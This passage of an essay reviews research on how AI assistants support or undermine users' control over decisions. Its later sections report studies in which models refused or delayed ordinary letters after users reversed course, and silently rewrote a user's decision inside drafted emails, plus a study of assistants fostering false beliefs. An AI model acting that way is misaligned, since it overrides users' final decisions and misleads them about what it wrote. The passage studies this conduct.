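A system can also organise the relevant evidence and leave the conclusion to the person, who then weighs the evidence instead of confirming a single answer. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (Ma, Jazmati and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach with 800 people. Participants had 15 minutes and 15 documents to prepare for a negotiation over food aid to a refugee camp. One group worked without AI, a second had a chatbot, and a third received a finished AI analysis of both sides' interests, their common ground and a possible deal. The fourth group started with the same headings but no content, and the AI filled them in as participants discussed the case with it.

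Participants then answered questions about the case, and an AI grader counted how many of the points listed by two experienced negotiators their answers covered. AI help raised coverage by 3.65 percentage points on average, and the two organised formats raised it by 2.36 points more than the plain chatbot did. These formats did not detectably help people foresee the risks of the deals they proposed.

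Felt ownership, in contrast, was 0.42 standard deviations lower with AI than without it, and 0.23 lower with the organised formats than with the chatbot. People who built the analysis step by step reported about as much ownership as those who received it complete, although they found the preparation less effortful. Yet all four groups reported almost the same control over the process, between 5.04 and 5.12 on a seven-point scale. They seem to have felt in charge of the preparation without feeling that it was their own.

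Two features of the experiment limit this conclusion. Only 45% to 55% of the people in each group finished the study, and the rate differed between groups, so those who finished may not be comparable across groups. The finished analysis also included a suggested deal, and one that presented only neutral evidence might reduce the sense of ownership less.

Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, in *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, propose giving doctors two competing diagnoses, each with a persuasive argument. In one version a single system presents both, and in another, two systems argue against each other. Because both arguments sound convincing, the doctor has to return to the patient's symptoms to choose between them. The study is still in progress, and the article reports no results. All participants receive single recommendations first and competing ones second, so any difference between the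 two could partly reflect practice or tiredness.

The study's questionnaire scores influence, ownership and responsibility separately, which is better than a single average, but the scores still mix different meanings. The ownership items include feeling "fully in control", which belongs to the sense of agency. One responsibility item is about who bears legal or financial liability, and a doctor who knows the law could agree with it whether or not she feels responsible.

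### Asking questions

An AI system can use questions to direct a person's attention to a weak point without telling her what to conclude. If the loan system recommends refusal, it might ask the officer what the recommendation assumes about next year's orders. She may then realise that the recommendation relies on last year's figures.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied 214 people who used AI for writing tasks. The AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another answered questions about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both sets, and a fourth answered none. Questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental load, while asking both sets seemed ineffective or even harmful.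 The study examined reliance and mental load, not whether the questions made the text feel more like the writer's own.

Users thought the "what if" questions were more helpful, even though the questions about assumptions worked better. A company that chose between them by asking its customers would have picked the less effective questions. Such mistakes are likely because people dislike effort. *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, in Communications of the ACM, describes a review of more than 100 studies, which found that people prefer to avoid mental effort across a wide range of tasks.

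An AI system can also ask questions before it produces anything. *Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) describes a tool for making images, stories and videos that shows users what it has assumed about their request. If someone asks for a cat hosting a party, the tool might add a patio that the user never mentioned, mark it as a guess, and let the user remove it. It also asks questions with several possible answers, including "You Decide". The tool is meant to have people settle the main choices before a polished result anchors their thinking.

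Eight people from the researchers' institution tried the tool and compared it with their usual AI tools. On a scale where 3 meant no change, average ratings were 4.09 for agency, 3.89 for control, 3.22 for ownership and 2.75 for authorship. These figures are only suggestive, because the participants were few, all were colleagues, and there was no control group. Their comments are more informative. One participant said the tool's questions revealed things they had not thought through. Another, after choosing from the tool's options at every step, felt no ownership of the result and no longer knew whether it was what they had wanted. A bank officer might feel the same if the bank turned their judgement into a series of menus.

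### "Should I take this job?"

Suppose a woman has a job offer that pays $4,000 a year more after tax and adds five hours of travel a week. She pastes the contract into a chat assistant and asks, "Should I take this job?" It could answer in at least three ways.

| Type of answer | What the assistant does | What it leaves to her |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Tells her to accept, because the pay and prospects are better | Whether to agree with a conclusion that relies on its guess about her priorities |
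| Comparison | Sets out the pay, travel, contract terms and unknowns, with no verdict | How much each of these matters, and the choice |
| Questions | Asks what she would choose today, why, and what would change her mind, then offers an opinion if she wants one | Which considerations count, how much they matter, and most of the work |

The recommendation is quick, and she can still reject it. But if she hasn't yet thought about what five more hours of travel a week would mean for her family, she may never do so. The comparison makes her think about it, though it can also steer her. The extra travel adds up to 230 hours over 46 working weeks, so the assistant could describe the same raise as $4,000 a year or as about $17 for each of those hours. The questions give her the most influence over the reasoning, but they may annoy someone who has been thinking about the offer for weeks and wants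 a second opinion.

An assistant can withhold a recommendation and still give the facts. If the contract makes her repay $6,000 of training costs if she leaves within two years, the assistant should mention it in all three answers. Keeping quiet so that she can "decide for herself" would leave her with a worse decision and no more control over it. If she has heard the considerations and still asks for an opinion, refusing to give one overrides her choice about how to decide.

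### Published aims and observed conduct

In its Model Spec (2025), OpenAI tells its assistants to help users reach their own conclusions and never to steer them in pursuit of the assistant's own agenda. An assistant may push back if a request seems to go against the user's long-term interests, but it should respect the user's final decision. In its constitution for Claude (January 2026), Anthropic asks the model to respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, offer balanced perspectives, and encourage independent thinking over reliance on Claude. Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, such as asking for code without wanting to learn to write it.

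These statements describe what the companies want and don't establish how the assistants behave. The aims can also conflict. Respecting the job seeker's wishes is a reason to give her the verdict she asked for, but protecting her independent judgement is a reason to ask her questions first.

In an Anthropic study, *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used automated classifiers to rate about 1.5 million conversations with Claude for their potential to disempower users. They found severe potential for false beliefs about reality in about 1 in 1,300 conversations, for value judgements that were not authentically the user's own in about 1 in 2,100, and for actions that went against the user's values in about 1 in 6,000, or roughly 250 conversations in the sample.

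Users were more likely to give a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential. Approval fell below the usual level when there were signs that users had adopted the assistant's value judgements or acted on what it said, but it stayed high when they had adopted false beliefs. Immediate ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an assistant has left a decision with its user. The rates are uncertain because an AI classifier judged risk from the text of a conversation, which seldom showed what the user did next. The company was also studying its own product.

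In *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), Sturgeon, Samuelson and other researchers outside the AI developers tested assistants on six kinds of behaviour, including asking clarifying questions, leaving important decisions to the user and not manipulating the user's values. They used language models to write the simulated requests and grade the answers. Support for users' agency was low to moderate, with large differences between developers. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, which a single score for "supporting agency" would have hidden.

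### When the user changes her mind

In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested whether assistants carry out a decision that contradicts an earlier conversation. A simulated executive spent ten rounds discussing the removal of a senior employee, Alex, with each of six models. The executive then reversed direction and asked for a letter, such as one offering Alex the job back. In a second scenario, a founder who had been planning to take her company public decided to keep it private and asked for an email telling the board. The last column of the table counts the emails that told the board the company would stay private.

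| Model | Letters about Alex delivered (of 45) | Delivered letters with unrequested changes | Board emails written as asked (of 15) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 | 9 | 0 |
| GLM-5 | 34 | 13 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 | 29 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 for the board email) | 45 | 9 | 0 |

Five models wrote all 130 letters about Alex when they received the requests with no earlier conversation, so the requests alone don't explain the models' objections. After the conversation, Claude usually asked the executive to explain or reconsider before writing anything. GPT-5.5 always wrote the letter about Alex, but in 13 of 15 cases GPT-5.4 wrote the board an email that changed the founder's decision, for example by saying that the listing was only on hold.

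Some of this resistance is defensible, because the executive gave no reason for the reversal and a careful human assistant might also ask what had changed. Altering the decision inside the letter is harder to defend. Neither kind of response fits well with the companies' stated aim of respecting a user's final decision. The scenarios were artificial and developers have since released newer models, so the rates may not describe current assistants.

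Yang then tested what people do when this happens. In a fictional investment scenario, 360 participants used an AI assistant, whose replies Yang had scripted, to write a letter supporting a start-up. They later chose to withdraw their money and asked the assistant for a cancellation letter. When it complied, 88.3% sent the cancellation. For another group, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change, and 75.0% sent that letter while 11.7% sent a cancellation.

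These participants had the final choice, since they could approve the letter, hold it or ask for changes. They were no more likely than people with the compliant assistant to say that the assistant had questioned their decision or tried to change their minds. Yang concludes that being able to approve a document does not by itself mean that a person controls what the document does. The job seeker could lose control in the same way if she asked for a letter declining the offer and approved one that asked for two more weeks.

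The 75% figure probably overstates how many people acted against their wishes. Even with the compliant assistant, 43.3% later said they preferred to suspend the investment, so many participants were not firmly committed to cancelling. Of the 45 who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted to suspend. The letter may have changed their minds, or they may have adjusted their answers to match what they had sent. The other 11 still said they wanted to cancel, so they are the clearest cases of people acting against their wishes.

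Asking permission to advise also had a drawback. When the assistant asked participants whether they wanted to hear its view or go ahead, only 60.7% sent the cancellation. Yang treats this as a loss of task completion, but some participants may have used the pause to reach a decision they preferred. Others may have stopped because they had to repeat their request before they got a draft. The experiment can't distinguish participants who usefully reconsidered from those who gave up, so it supports Yang's advice to save such questions for high-stakes decisions.

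### Feeling in charge

A design can also make people feel more ownership without giving them more influence, as letting them adjust a forecast by two percentiles may have done. Personalisation might have a similar effect. Several people surveyed by Wei and colleagues felt that they had shaped an assistant in their own way until it was "their AI", although the researchers suggest that people used similar methods.

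If a bank adds a box for the officer's first judgement, her ownership ratings may rise even if she has little more say in the decisions. She might type "refuse" every time because she knows what the system usually recommends. The bank would learn more by checking whether her first judgements depend on what is in the files, whether she changes them for good reasons, and whether the letter that reaches the applicant matches her decision.
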